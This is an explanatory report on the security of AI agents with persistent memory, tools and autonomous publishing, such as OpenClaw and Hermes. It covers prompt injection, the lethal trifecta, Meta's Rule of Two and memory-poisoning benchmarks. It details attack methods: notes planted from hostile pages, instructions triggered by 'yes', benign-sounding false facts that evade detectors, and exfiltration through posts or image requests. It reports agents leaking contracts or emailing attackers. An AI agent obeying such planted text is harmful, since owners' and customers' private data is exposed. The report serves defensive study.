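# AI agents that remember, use tools and publish: their security gaps and the layers they need

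## What are these agents made of, and how does outside text get into them?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions, has them carried out and reads the results. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for a person to use as they choose, an agent can send an email or run a command itself. It works on behalf of an owner, the person or organisation whose instructions it should follow.

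Some agents run around the clock, keep notes from one conversation to the next and post publicly without anyone checking first. OpenClaw, earlier called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, is an open-source framework for building them. It connects a language model the owner chooses to messaging apps, files, a command line and a scheduler. Moltbook, a Reddit-style site open only to AI agents, gained 2.6 million registered agents in its first weeks, according to *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026). In that study, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break OpenClaw agents in a live laboratory.

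These agents spend much of their time reading text that strangers wrote, such as incoming mail, web pages and comments. The security problem starts because their owners also give them orders in text.

### The loop

A language model turns text into more text. It keeps nothing between calls, so information can influence its next output only if it is in the context window, the text that the surrounding program assembles and passes to the model. The model outputs either a message or a tool call, which is a structured request naming a function and its arguments. A tool is any function the agent can call to read from or change something outside the model, such as a mailbox, a shell or a website. The program runs the function, adds the result to the context and calls the model again, repeating this until an output contains no tool call.

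OpenClaw's basic tools run shell commands and read, write and edit files. In an example from *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026), a security analysis of the framework, the model is asked to list some files and outputs a call to the tool `exec` with the command `ls -la` as its argument. Ordinary code, not the model, then runs the command, so other code could check the call first and refuse it.

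Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, describe one step of the loop with a formula that, slightly simplified, reads

$$a_t \sim f(p,\, T_{t-1},\, M_t)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $a_t$ is the action it produces at step $t$, and the prompt $p$ is the owner's request. The trajectory $T_{t-1}$ lists all earlier actions in the task, each with its result, and $M_t$ is the agent's memory. The paper's example is a cooking assistant whose user asks for a healthy dinner recipe and its ingredients. The assistant searches a recipe database, asks which dish the user prefers, checks the pantry and orders what is missing. Its memory might hold a dietary restriction from an earlier conversation, so the user doesn't have to repeat it.

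The owner writes only the first of those three inputs, $p$. The trajectory includes whatever the tools return, such as text from a recipe blog, and the memory holds whatever the agent saved. An outsider who cannot change $p$ may still be able to get text into the other two.

### What the agent keeps

Persistent memory is text that an agent stores in one session and reads back in later ones. Some of it records facts, such as the owner's time zone or a server's address. Some records past experience, such as what the agent tried and how it turned out. The rest is instructions for recurring jobs, called procedures, or skills in many frameworks. A false fact can make an answer wrong, while an error in a procedure can add an unwanted step every time the agent does the job.

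OpenClaw keeps all of this as plain text files in a folder called the workspace. Shapira and colleagues documented the arrangement as it stood in February 2026 (version 2026.2.9):

| File | What it holds | When it reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Operating instructions: rules, priorities, how to use memory | Every turn |
| SOUL.md, IDENTITY.md | Persona, tone, name | Every turn |
| USER.md | Information about the owner | Every turn |
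| TOOLS.md | Notes on local tools and conventions | Every turn |
| HEARTBEAT.md | Checklist for periodic check-ins | Every turn |
| MEMORY.md | Long-term facts, preferences and decisions | Every turn, in private sessions only |
| Daily logs | Running notes, one file per day | When the agent opens or searches them |

The default AGENTS.md tells the agent to read the logs for today and yesterday when a session starts. For skills, according to OpenClaw's *System prompt*, the program gives the model only a short list of those available, and the model opens the full text of one when a task calls for it.

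The agent could edit every file in the table, including its own operating instructions. *ZoneClaw* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) represents the context at the start of a session as $C_0 = W \parallel u$, meaning the workspace $W$ followed by the user's instruction $u$. Nothing in the combined text shows which lines of $W$ the owner typed and which the agent copied from somewhere else.

Outside text can also enter the agent's files during long sessions. When the context window is nearly full, the program replaces the working history with a summary so that the agent can continue, a step called compaction. Because the summary loses detail, OpenClaw first runs a turn, hidden from the owner, that prompts the agent to save anything important to disk. The history it chooses from can include a web page it read an hour earlier.

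Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, shares this design with OpenClaw. It also saves memories by itself, and according to Nous Research's *Which File Does What?*, a saved entry will be in the system prompt, the block of standing instructions at the top of the context, from the next session onward.

### Acting and publishing on a timer

OpenClaw has two ways to start work without a person present. In the February version, a heartbeat woke the agent every 30 minutes by default and prompted it to go through the checklist in HEARTBEAT.md and act on anything that needed attention. Cron jobs, named after the Unix scheduler, run at set times, for instance to send a briefing at seven each morning.

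Publishing means making content available to people or systems beyond the owner's control, for example as a blog post, a public comment or a software package. It is autonomous when nobody reviews the content first. Moltbook combined autonomous publishing with the timer. *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw*, by the security company Irregular, reports that signing an agent up amounted to adding one task to its heartbeat checklist: fetch the latest posts and engage. The agent then read strangers' posts and wrote to them at intervals while its owner was away. The agent could also edit the checklist file, so a post copied into it became a standing task.

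In early 2026, such agents had the machinery to act unattended, but it did not yet work well. Shapira and colleagues found that both timers were buggy and that scheduled tasks often failed to run. Most actions in their laboratory began with a human message, and even when told to act autonomously, the agents tended to ask for detailed instructions. The agents also carried memories unreliably from one session to the next.

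OpenClaw has since rebuilt much of it. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, heartbeats are now ordinary scheduled jobs and the program no longer reads HEARTBEAT.md when it runs, although a new installation still gets a "Proactive check" every 30 minutes. The flush before compaction remains on by default, but under the standard memory plugin it is now allowed to add only to the day's log (*Memory overview*). A background process handles most writes to MEMORY.md, and the program labels entries in its memory index by origin so that it can keep outside text out of that file. *Memory architecture* also lists the instruction files as written by "Human only".

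That phrase seems to describe who is supposed to write the files, since it doesn't prevent others from writing them. According to OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion*, even a session barred from feeding the memory process can edit MEMORY.md or another workspace file if its tools permit. File tools can also reach parts of the computer outside the workspace unless the owner turns on sandboxing, according to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*. Ma and colleagues, writing in October 2026, still describe workspace files that carry no authority labels. Their description fits the February design better than the current documentation, so readers should know which of the two their results apply to.

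### One stream of text

Untrusted content is any text that an outsider could have written or altered, including web pages, incoming mail and many tool results. Prompt injection is untrusted content that the model treats as instructions.

Outside text can steer an agent because the model receives everything as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes. The owner's request, the memory files and the web page are all in that sequence. Special markers divide it into roles: system instructions, user messages, the model's own reasoning and replies, and tool output. Developers train models to rank these roles, so that a model can use tool output as information without following instructions in it. But this ranking is a learned tendency, and no mechanism stops text in a low-ranking role from influencing what the model does next.

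Databases once had a similar weakness. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form, and a careless program pastes them into its query. Programmers solved this by sending the query and the form's contents separately, so that the database never interprets the contents as commands. A language model has no separate channel for outside text. An official of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, said that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". The official thought it very possible that prompt injection will never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

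In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether role markers nonetheless act as a second channel. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of the role markers and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal activations which marker surrounded a passage. Because the wording didn't vary between roles, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. They then ran the probe on a short conversation about gardening. The model's reasoning passages registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85% with correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user markers.

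So the passage's style determined how the model classified it, and the marker had little effect. The gardening test used one small open model, gpt-oss-20b, but the pattern held when Ye and colleagues put user-style text inside tool-output markers, which is how a real injection arrives. In one model, that text still had an 88% probability of registering as the user's, against 9% for tool output. A web page written in the owner's style can therefore get some of the authority of the owner's own messages.

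Not every instruction in outside text is an attack. An owner may, for example, tell an agent to follow an online installation guide. Siu and colleagues therefore define indirect prompt injection, which arrives through content rather than from the user, by two conditions that must both hold: the agent follows instructions from a source without the authority to give them, and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. The same instruction to delete a file can be housekeeping in one session and sabotage in another, so a filter that looks only at the wording cannot distinguish the two cases.

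### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described this sort of failure in 1988, long before language models. His example was a compiler, a program that translates source code, on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive its debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. That user had no permission to write there, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the bills. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, meaning a program that an outsider causes to misuse its legitimate powers.

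An agent with a mailbox and a shell is a deputy in this sense. The NCSC recommends treating prompt injection as a confused-deputy problem rather than a form of code injection, but cautions that the traditional fixes do not carry over (a caveat The Record also reports). Hardy's compiler could be fixed by having each file name arrive with the permission of whoever supplied it, so that the compiler could no longer use its own authority on a user's request. A model, however, blends the owner's request and a stranger's paragraph into one output, and no permission stays attached to either. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* therefore advises designers to accept that the system is "inherently confusable" and to judge the possible damage by asking what an attacker could do with direct access to its tools.

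### The attacker, and an example

Ma and colleagues assume a fairly weak attacker. In their setup, the user is honest, the model and tool code are sound, and the memory starts out clean. The attacker cannot alter the user's instructions or the stored files, and need not know which model the agent runs on. The attacker controls only some content that the agent may come across in legitimate work, such as an email, a forum post or a web page. Siu and colleagues also consider stronger attackers, including hostile users, but the weak attacker is the first to worry about, because anyone who can put up a web page has the access this attacker needs.

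This assumption leaves out stolen passwords, dishonest owners and malicious code. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* warns of skills from unknown developers with harmful instructions hidden in their descriptions or their code. Only the descriptions count here, because they are text that the agent reads. OpenClaw's own threat model puts prompt injection outside the scope of vulnerability reports unless the attack also gets past another boundary. Much of what the weak attacker can do is therefore not a reportable flaw under OpenClaw's rules.

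Suppose an AI agent works for the head of a small software firm. It reads her mail and the web, keeps notes between sessions and automatically posts to the firm's public blog every Friday. She asks it to research a topic, and it opens a page that an attacker has prepared. The page contains ordinary material along with a plausible remark about how company blogs should present their customers. The agent saves the remark as a note on blog style. She gets the research she asked for and sees no sign that anything has gone wrong.

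Three weeks later the Friday job opens a new session and the program loads the notes. The model drafts a post about a recent project. Following the stored convention, it looks up the customer in the mailbox and publishes the customer's name, contact details and contract terms. In the notation of Siu and colleagues, $p$ that Friday is the owner's standing instruction, and the trajectory contains only her mailbox and her blog. The attacker's contribution is in $M$, in the agent's own words, and the page it came from may no longer exist.

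## Why is the combination riskier than its parts?

The software firm's agent could leak the customer's contract because it read a stranger's page, had access to the owner's mailbox and could post to a public blog. If any one of the three had been missing, the contract would have stayed private. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) named this combination and listed its elements as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could send the data to a thief.

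Sometimes a single tool supplies all three parts of the trifecta. Willison's example is GitHub's official connector for AI agents. It lets an agent read issues, which anyone can file on a public software project. It also lets the agent read the owner's private code and open a pull request, a proposed change that can expose that code. More often, owners build the trifecta themselves by installing several tools that each seem harmless. Vendors have fixed most of the reported cases by blocking the route through which data could leave, but they can't do that for a combination that an owner put together. Such a route is also easy to overlook, because any web request can carry stolen data in its address, even a request to load an image.

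Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this warning into a design limit. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have "no more than two of the following three properties within a session":

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can have access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three in a single session should not run unsupervised. Its actions need a person's approval or some other reliable check. This rule is modeled on a 2019 guideline for Google's Chromium browser, which lets code combine at most two of these three: untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

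Property C is broader than Willison's third element. Willison (2025) welcomed the change in *New prompt injection papers* because the trifecta covers only data theft, while an injected instruction can also make an agent change or destroy things. Meta gives the example of an email agent with all three properties, which could comply with the rule by reading mail only from trusted senders (dropping A), by working in a test environment with no real data (dropping B), or by sending mail only to trusted recipients or after a human has checked the draft (dropping C).

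### Two sessions that each pass

Meta's limit applies to a session, and Meta describes a new session as one "with a fresh context window". That boundary makes sense for an agent without memory, because anything a hostile page put into the context disappears when the session ends. But an agent with persistent memory loads part of its past into the new session.

Suppose the head of the software firm has read Meta's post and splits her agent's work in two. Research sessions get the web and the notes, but no mailbox and no blog. The Friday session gets the mailbox, the blog and the notes, but no web. Since strangers can also write to her, she limits the Friday session to mail from existing customers. (mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a commentary on Meta's post, calls telling untrusted mail from private mail the big problem here. Assume that her filter works perfectly.)

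| | Research session | Friday session |
|---|---|---|
| A: untrustworthy inputs | Yes, web pages | No web, known senders only |
| B: private data | No | Yes, the mailbox |
| C: change state or communicate | Only by writing a note | Yes, the blog |

The attack then runs as before:

1. In the research session, the agent reads the attacker's page and saves its remark about customers as a note on blog style.
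2. The session ends, and the program discards its context.
3. On Friday, the program opens a fresh context window and loads the notes into it.
4. The model follows the note, looks up the customer in the mailbox and publishes the contract terms.

Each session complies with the rule because it has at most two of the three properties. The research session has $S_1 = \{A\}$, or $\{A, C\}$ if writing a note counts as changing state, and the Friday session has $S_2 = \{B, C\}$. But the rule limits each session separately, and the attack only requires that the sessions connected by memory have all three properties between them, as these do ($S_1 \cup S_2 = \{A, B, C\}$).

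mbgsec noticed part of this when the rule came out, and asked whether "change state" includes the agent's internal state. The blog's guess was that it doesn't, and that it would need to for agents with a persistent scratch pad. But counting the note as a change of state wouldn't stop this attack, because the research session would still have only two properties. What would stop it is counting the stored note as an untrustworthy input when the Friday session loads it. That session would then have all three properties and would need supervision.

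Meta's wording allows that reading, and it fits the stated aim of keeping an attack from completing the chain from A to B to C. But Meta's post doesn't mention memory, and a developer who takes "fresh context window" literally will think that nothing carries over from earlier sessions. The stricter reading also limits what the agent can do. If one note from an outside page gets into a file that the program loads every time, every later session has property A, and the agent must permanently give up private data, outward action or its independence. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested a policy of this kind on an email assistant. The policy stopped every attack, but the assistant could no longer read the inbox and then send a reply by itself.

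Experiments show that an attack can persist into a new context window. Ma and colleagues started each second session with the saved workspace but no conversation history, and in most trials without a defence the attacker's text still determined what the agent did. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) classifies prompt injections by whether their influence outlasts the session, separately from whether the text arrives from the user or from outside content. An attack works across sessions only if its influence survives in storage, enters a later context and affects behaviour there. The original wording need not survive, so searching the notes for the attacker's sentences may find nothing.

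Memory also gives the attacker's text a better position in the second session than it had in the first. Das and colleagues point out that when a program loads memory at the start of a session, the text arrives in the system prompt and not as a tool result. Many defences check tool results, and developers train models to trust the system prompt most.

The rule can also miss private data that the user types into the conversation. In Das and colleagues' attack, the agent reads a malicious email and stores its instruction. Much later, the user asks for help with a tax return and mentions their income, and the agent emails that message to the attacker. The agent was never given access to a tax database. Das and colleagues therefore list three things that make an agent vulnerable: a persistent memory, a tool that reads untrusted content and a tool that transmits data. They don't list access to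 private files as a separate requirement.

Memory can also carry secrets from one session to another. In a test case from *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), an agent stores a confidential revenue forecast on day 1 and retrieves the note on day 4 while drafting a report on operations. A session with no access to the original document can therefore still disclose its contents. So an owner who removes the Friday session's access to the mailbox also needs to check what earlier sessions copied from it.

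### What publishing adds

Under Meta's rule, posting to a blog and sending an email both count as property C, but an attacker can collect stolen data much more easily from a blog. One of Meta's remedies for the email agent is a list of trusted recipients, but a public page has no recipients to restrict. A list of approved destinations wouldn't stop the attacker either, because any sensible list would include the firm's blog, which anyone can read.

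Lists of approved destinations are fragile even for private channels. Willison describes an attack on Salesforce's AgentForce, which loaded images only from approved web domains. One of those domains had expired, so researchers registered it and received the customer data. With a public channel, an attacker doesn't need to own the destination. In another case Willison reports, a developer's agent reads customer support tickets from a database that also holds secret access tokens. A hostile ticket can get the agent to copy the tokens into a reply in the same ticket, where the attacker can read them. The agent's owner may think of that reply as a database entry, not as publishing.

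An ordinary task can combine all of these. Palo Alto Networks gives the example of asking OpenClaw to research a topic and write social media posts about it. A hidden instruction in a search result could make the agent read secrets and include them in a post that nobody checks before it is published.

Deleting a published post doesn't remove the copies others have made. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that disclosure cannot always be undone, and suggests asking what an agent's "maximum completed effect" is, meaning the most consequential outcome it can produce before somebody else has to make a decision. If the firm's agent only drafted the Friday post, that effect would be a bad draft. Because the agent publishes automatically, it could leave a customer's contract on the open web for a whole weekend before anyone notices.

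Other agents also read what an agent publishes. Microsoft notes that a single malicious post on Moltbook can reach many agents, because they fetch the site's content on a schedule. One agent's property C then supplies another's property A, so the forbidden combination can form across several agents, as it did across two sessions.

### Repeated exposure

An agent that works around the clock gives an attacker many attempts. The figures here are an illustration and not a measurement, and they assume that each attempt is independent of the others. If one hostile page succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ hostile pages is

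$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each attack attempt succeeds with probability $p = 0.01$, the chance that at least one of $n = 200$ independent attempts succeeds is about 87%. Willison gives a defence that stops 99% of attacks a failing grade because an attacker will keep looking until they find the remaining 1%.

Memory affects how long a successful attack lasts. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success each day. If the agent clears its memory every night, the attacker controls it on 1% of days. If it never clears its memory and a planted note keeps working, the attacker stays in control from the first success onwards. The chance of at least one success by day 100 is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

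The forgetful agent isn't safe either, since it also has a 63% chance of at least one bad day in the hundred. But it would average one bad day, while the agent that never forgets would average about 37. Clearing the memory every week would reduce the share of bad days to about 4%, and clearing it every 30 days would reduce it to about 14%, but this would also erase whatever useful things the agent had learned.

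Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the risk. If all 200 pages contain the same text and the agent reacts to it identically each time, the chance of a success stays at 1%. An attacker who sees what fails and rewrites it will succeed more often than the formula predicts. Most pages are not hostile, so an agent may take a long time to encounter 200 that are. The assumption that a planted note keeps working is more plausible, because Das and colleagues found no systematic decline in their attack's success over 100 harmless sessions.

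### Is memory a fourth element?

Two companies extended Willison's list when OpenClaw became popular in early 2026. Palo Alto Networks called persistent memory a fourth capability and described attacks in which harmless-looking fragments accumulate in memory and only later combine into an instruction. Trend Micro called persistence a "fourth multiplier".

Palo Alto Networks and Trend Micro sell security products, so they have an interest in adding to the list of risks. Trend Micro's article recommends one of its own products as part of the solution. Both companies' articles describe possible attacks but don't measure how often they work. The experiments by Ma and colleagues and by Das and colleagues are better evidence that memory is a serious risk, because they tested whether an attack can carry over from one session to the next.

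Calling memory a fourth element is slightly misleading. Data theft requires all three of Willison's elements, so removing any one of them prevents it. An agent with all three but no memory can still leak everything in a single session. Memory instead removes the need for the three to be present at the same time. Trend Micro's "multiplier" and Palo Alto Networks' "accelerant" describe this role more accurately.

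### Are such lists too coarse?

A yes-or-no list of capabilities doesn't show how much each one can do. An agent that can see the owner's calendar and write to one colleague may tick the same three boxes as an agent with access to her whole mailbox and a public blog. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) favors assessing the blast radius, which is everything that one mistake or compromise can reach before someone must grant new permission. That depends on the agent's actual credentials, file permissions and network routes. In one practitioner's account, deleting the backup after the production system took no additional capability. If the backup had been out of reach, the same boxes would have been ticked, but the damage would have been far smaller.

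Coarse lists can also lead to overly broad remedies, such as removing a whole property, which may leave an agent safe but not very useful. The same work argues against blocking an entire command-line program that can make harmless reads as well as destructive requests, and reports that agents with overly narrow permissions made decisions from incomplete information.

The objection is correct that the lists can't rank agents by potential harm, which can differ enormously between two agents with all three properties. It is a weaker reason to discard the lists, because theft often requires very little capability. An access token is a short string, and one image request can carry it out of the system. Someone who judged the outbound channel by its size would probably have let that request through.

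A list of forbidden combinations can also be checked before the agent runs. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) does this for skills that are safe individually but not together. It defines ten such combinations, including a version of the trifecta that flags any set of skills that can together access credentials, read files and send network traffic. This pattern omits exposure to untrusted content, which depends on how someone uses the agent, so the researchers leave it to a separate test. They also grade the patterns by severity, rating the trifecta critical, simpler forms of data theft high and reconnaissance medium. These grades are based on the type of capability, not the particular files or accounts involved.

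Meta's rule is less binary in practice than it sounds. Its travel assistant still makes bookings and web requests, but a person confirms each booking and the assistant can't visit web addresses it has made up. Meta counts these limits as removing property C. So someone has to decide how much restriction is enough, which is the question of degree raised in the objection.

By the count, the software firm's Friday job must lose a property or get a reviewer. Looking at what the job needs suggests a simpler change. The agent doesn't need a mailbox to write about a finished project, so the owner could replace the mailbox with a short list of projects and facts she is happy to make public. The attacker's note could still spoil a post, but it could no longer put contract terms into one unless an earlier session had saved them in the agent's notes.

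## How does one piece of untrusted text become a memory that acts weeks later?

Memory poisoning means getting an agent to store attacker-chosen text that influences it in later sessions. The software firm's agent read the attacker's page and saved part of it to memory as a note that looked harmless at the time. Three weeks later, the agent loaded the note in a new session, acted on it and leaked the customer's contract. Such an attack fails if any of these four stages fails: reading, saving, loading or acting.

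The attacker only has to take part in the first stage. A threat analyst quoted in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) says the later harm happens "in a conversation the attacker has nothing to do with". The attacker therefore has to prepare for the later stages without seeing how the agent responds.

### Four ways into memory

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways agents write to long-term memory into four channels, which differ in what starts the write and what decides its content.

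Text can enter an agent's memory through an explicit instruction, when the agent finds a command to remember something and stores what it says. Users give such commands whenever they ask an agent to remember a preference. Text on a web page can trigger the same behavior by stating a preference as if it were the user's, because the model receives the page's text and the user's messages in one stream.

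Under a **standing retention policy**, the system prompt tells the agent to save whatever seems relevant or important, and the model applies that rule to incoming text. An attacker needs only a false statement that seems worth keeping, without any command to save it. The remark about company blogs entered the firm's notes this way.

During compaction, the model chooses what to keep from a long session and tends to treat repetition as a sign of importance, so an attacker can repeat a claim several times in different words to get it kept. A long document can also fill the context window by itself and trigger compaction while the attacker's text is still there.

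Hermes can turn a task it has just finished into a reusable skill. If one step of the task came from an attacker's page, that step becomes part of the skill. Hermes also revises its skills as it uses them and treats any step that ran without an error as validated, so Dash and colleagues expect later revisions to build on the planted step. Their experiments cover only one later session, so they don't show how strong this compounding effect is.

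In the versions that Dash and colleagues studied, nothing checked the text between the model's decision to save it and the write to disk.

### ChatGPT and Gemini

The security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated the first channel on two consumer products before OpenClaw existed. In September 2024 he showed that a web page could make ChatGPT save a memory containing instructions. The macOS app then sent the user's conversations, including ones started later, to a server he controlled by putting the data in the addresses of images it loaded. OpenAI blocked this leak in an app update, but the update did not stop web content from writing memories.

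His Gemini demonstration, from February 2025, got around a safeguard that made Gemini less likely to use its tools while processing outside content. A document contained an instruction to save false facts the next time the user typed a word such as "yes". When the user typed it for an unrelated reason, Gemini recorded that he was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact of the attack as low. Gemini notified the user when it saved a memory, so an attentive user could delete it. Dash and colleagues cite this case, and one of the six attack types they tested works the same way.

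### MPBench

Their benchmark, MPBench, contains 3,240 attack cases. In each case, an agent does an ordinary task, such as handling email or files, and the material includes one passage written by an attacker. After the session, a second language model checks whether any entry in the agent's memory carries the attacker's instruction, even if reworded. The researchers then open a new session, make a related request and check whether the agent's response follows the planted entry. They tested OpenClaw and Hermes with default settings, both running on GPT-OSS-120B.

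The write rate $w$ is the share of cases in which the attacker's instruction reaches memory ("attack success" in the paper). The influence rate $r$ is the share of those writes that change the agent's behaviour in the later session. The chance that an attack succeeds at both steps is therefore $w \times r$, labelled "both" in the table. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | Channel | OpenClaw: write | influence | both | Hermes: write | influence | both |
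|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to remember | Instruction | 18.25 | 44.23 | 8.1 | 42.67 | 86.33 | 36.8 |
| Command that waits for a "yes" | Instruction | 67.89 | 13.79 | 9.4 | 76.00 | 92.76 | 70.5 |
| Repeated claim | Compaction | 45.10 | 11.31 | 5.1 | 85.17 | 69.86 | 59.5 |
| Plausible false fact | Policy | 8.33 | 5.93 | 0.5 | 64.50 | 42.12 | 27.2 |
| Fake record of a past success | Policy | 31.67 | 11.72 | 3.7 | 73.33 | 35.45 | 26.0 |
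| Step planted in a procedure | Procedure | n/a | n/a | n/a | 58.33 | 61.67 | 36.0 |
| Average | | 34.25 | 17.40 | 5.3 | 66.67 | 64.70 | 42.7 |

On average, about 5% of attacks completed every stage on OpenClaw, compared with more than 40% on Hermes. The attack on the software firm is a plausible-fact attack, the type with the largest relative difference between the two systems. Attacks of this type completed every stage 0.5% of the time on OpenClaw and more than 25% of the time on Hermes.

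Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to how freely each agent writes and loads memory. Hermes has a looser retention policy, and its memory reaches the compaction threshold after only 2,200 characters. Hermes also keeps saved memories in the system prompt, so a planted entry is always in the model's context. OpenClaw, they say, consults its memory only when the model calls a search tool. These differences make Hermes better at long tasks but also easier to poison.

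The account of how OpenClaw loads memory fits its daily logs better than MEMORY.md, which the February version loaded in every private session. If most of the planted entries ended up in the logs, that would help explain the low influence rate, but the published rates don't separate entries in the logs from those in MEMORY.md.

MPBench has two important limits. It tested only one model, and other models may write and act on memories at quite different rates. In the email, Slack and web-browsing cases, it also placed the attacker's passage in a labelled block next to the user's request, rather than delivering it through a tool, and told the agent to treat the passage as untrusted external data. An agent browsing the real web would get no such warning with a page, but it might also never open the page.

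### Nothing in the text looks hostile

Dash and colleagues also ran four prompt-injection detectors on the attacks. They divided the attacks into overt ones (the two kinds of command and the repeated claim) and plausible ones (false facts, fake records and planted steps). The last two columns give the share of each group that a detector caught.

| Detector | All attacks caught (%) | False alarms (%) | Overt (%) | Plausible (%) |
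|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33 | 0.33 | 51.67 | 18.34 |
| DataFilter | 23.00 | 53.33 | 28.86 | 10.74 |
| CommandSans | 52.33 | 45.00 | 68.33 | 28.34 |
| PromptArmor | 67.67 | 1.00 | 84.44 | 42.50 |

PromptArmor did best. It uses a general-purpose language model, here one with 70 billion parameters, to check whether a text contains an injection. But it caught plausible attacks at only half the rate of overt ones. Adapting the detectors or retraining them on memory attacks helped little. PIGuard's detection rate rose to 46.66% for plausible attacks but fell slightly for overt ones, and its false alarm rate rose to 5.33%. PromptArmor got slightly worse.

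These detectors look for signs of a command, such as an imperative verb or "from now on". One of the paper's false facts is a line in a network guide about where staff should re-enter their Wi-Fi credentials. A genuine guide would contain the same kind of line. This one is hostile because it is false and the attacker owns the web address it gives, but neither fact can be detected from the wording. A detector would need information about who wrote the guide or which addresses the company uses.

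Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, found an even larger drop. They wrote each attack in two versions, one worded as an order and one worded as a false statement or polite request. In one example, an email simply includes a colleague's supposed new address. PromptArmor, this time running on an OpenAI model, caught 85% of the attacks worded as orders and 6% of the others, while DataFilter caught none of either.

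A stronger model does help when the text contains an order. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) planted a fake compliance memo telling the agent to copy all outgoing email to an outside "auditor". Two small models used as judges, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, never flagged it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged it 50 times out of 50, with no false alarms on 50 harmless compliance documents. But all 50 trials used the same memo, which openly asked for mail to go to a stranger. None of these studies tested the strongest models on plausible false facts, which are harder to judge.

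### Coming up at the right moment

A stored entry does nothing until the agent loads it. Some agents load their whole memory every time. Others search it, usually by turning each entry and the new request into vectors (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and fetching the closest matches. To influence an email to a client through this kind of search, an attacker writes about emails to clients so that the entry will match the request.

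Torres and colleagues tested this with an attack they call GhostWriter. They built 16 scenarios in which the attacker's text arrives in an email or calendar invitation, and ran them on five memory systems (A-Mem, Mem0, ExpeL, Letta and MemoryOS). They ran each system on Llama 3.1 8B, which they hosted themselves, and on three provider-hosted models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash). Before each attack, the memory held a simulated working week of ordinary mail and meetings.

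The attacker's text reached memory about 98% of the time. These systems tend to store every interaction, so the attacker doesn't have to persuade them to save anything. With GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek, a later harmless request retrieved the planted entry in 79–100% of cases. Agents acted on it about 60% of the time, averaged over all systems and models. ExpeL was the least affected, at 28–63%. It stores past attempts at tasks, and Torres and colleagues think models treat these as examples to consider rather than established facts.

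In a comparison test, the agents stored standard attack text from AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, about as often. But it changed what they did later in at most 16.7% of cases, mainly because later requests seldom retrieved it.

### From stored to obeyed

Once loaded, a planted memory can change which tools an agent uses and in what order. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Steering*, call this a memory control-flow attack. They took 36 real tools from each of two popular frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex, and gave each tool a second version labelled as risky. They then stored a preference for the risky version, cleared the conversation and gave the agent an ordinary task. GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used the risky tool in 97.2–100% of trials. They never used it without a planted memory or with a harmless one.

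Changing the order of steps was harder but still worked in 52.8–69.4% of trials. In one example, an agent was supposed to assess a payment's risk and verify the user before paying. After the researchers stored a preference for a "fast flow", the agent went straight to the payment.

These rates apply once an attacker has got a rule into memory. In the published transcripts, the rule is typed in the user's turn, so the study offers little evidence about how outside text gets in. The system prompt also instructed the agent to follow stored preferences. Another line let those preferences override default guidelines. Removing it lowered the rate only to 94.4% for two models, and the rate did not fall for the third.

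In one variation, Xu and colleagues had a summary step condense the conversation before anything went to memory. The share of planted rules that reached memory fell to 61–64%, but every rule that got through still worked. Summarizing therefore made the agent less likely to store a planted rule, but no less likely to obey one it had stored.

Leong counted the two stages separately on 29 commercial model endpoints from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the first session, the user asks the agent to look up compliance rules in a document collection that contains the fake memo and save them to memory. After two unrelated sessions, the user asks in a fourth for a draft of a project update. Seven endpoints sent mail to the attacker in at least nine of ten runs, and eleven more did so at least once.

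GPT-5.4 stored the attacker's rule in all 40 of its runs but never sent the attacker anything, because it sent no email at all. The user had asked only for a draft and supplied no news to put in it. When Leong gave it the content and asked it to send the update, it copied in the attacker in all 20 runs. Under the same change, GPT-5.6-sol did so in 5 of 20 runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 6 of 20.

For those last two models, the result depended on how they had worded the note. Of the 17 runs in which memory held a plain order to forward mail, 11 leaked. None of the other 23 did, including those where the model had added that someone should verify the rule first. This was a small follow-up designed after the first results, so the pattern needs to be replicated.

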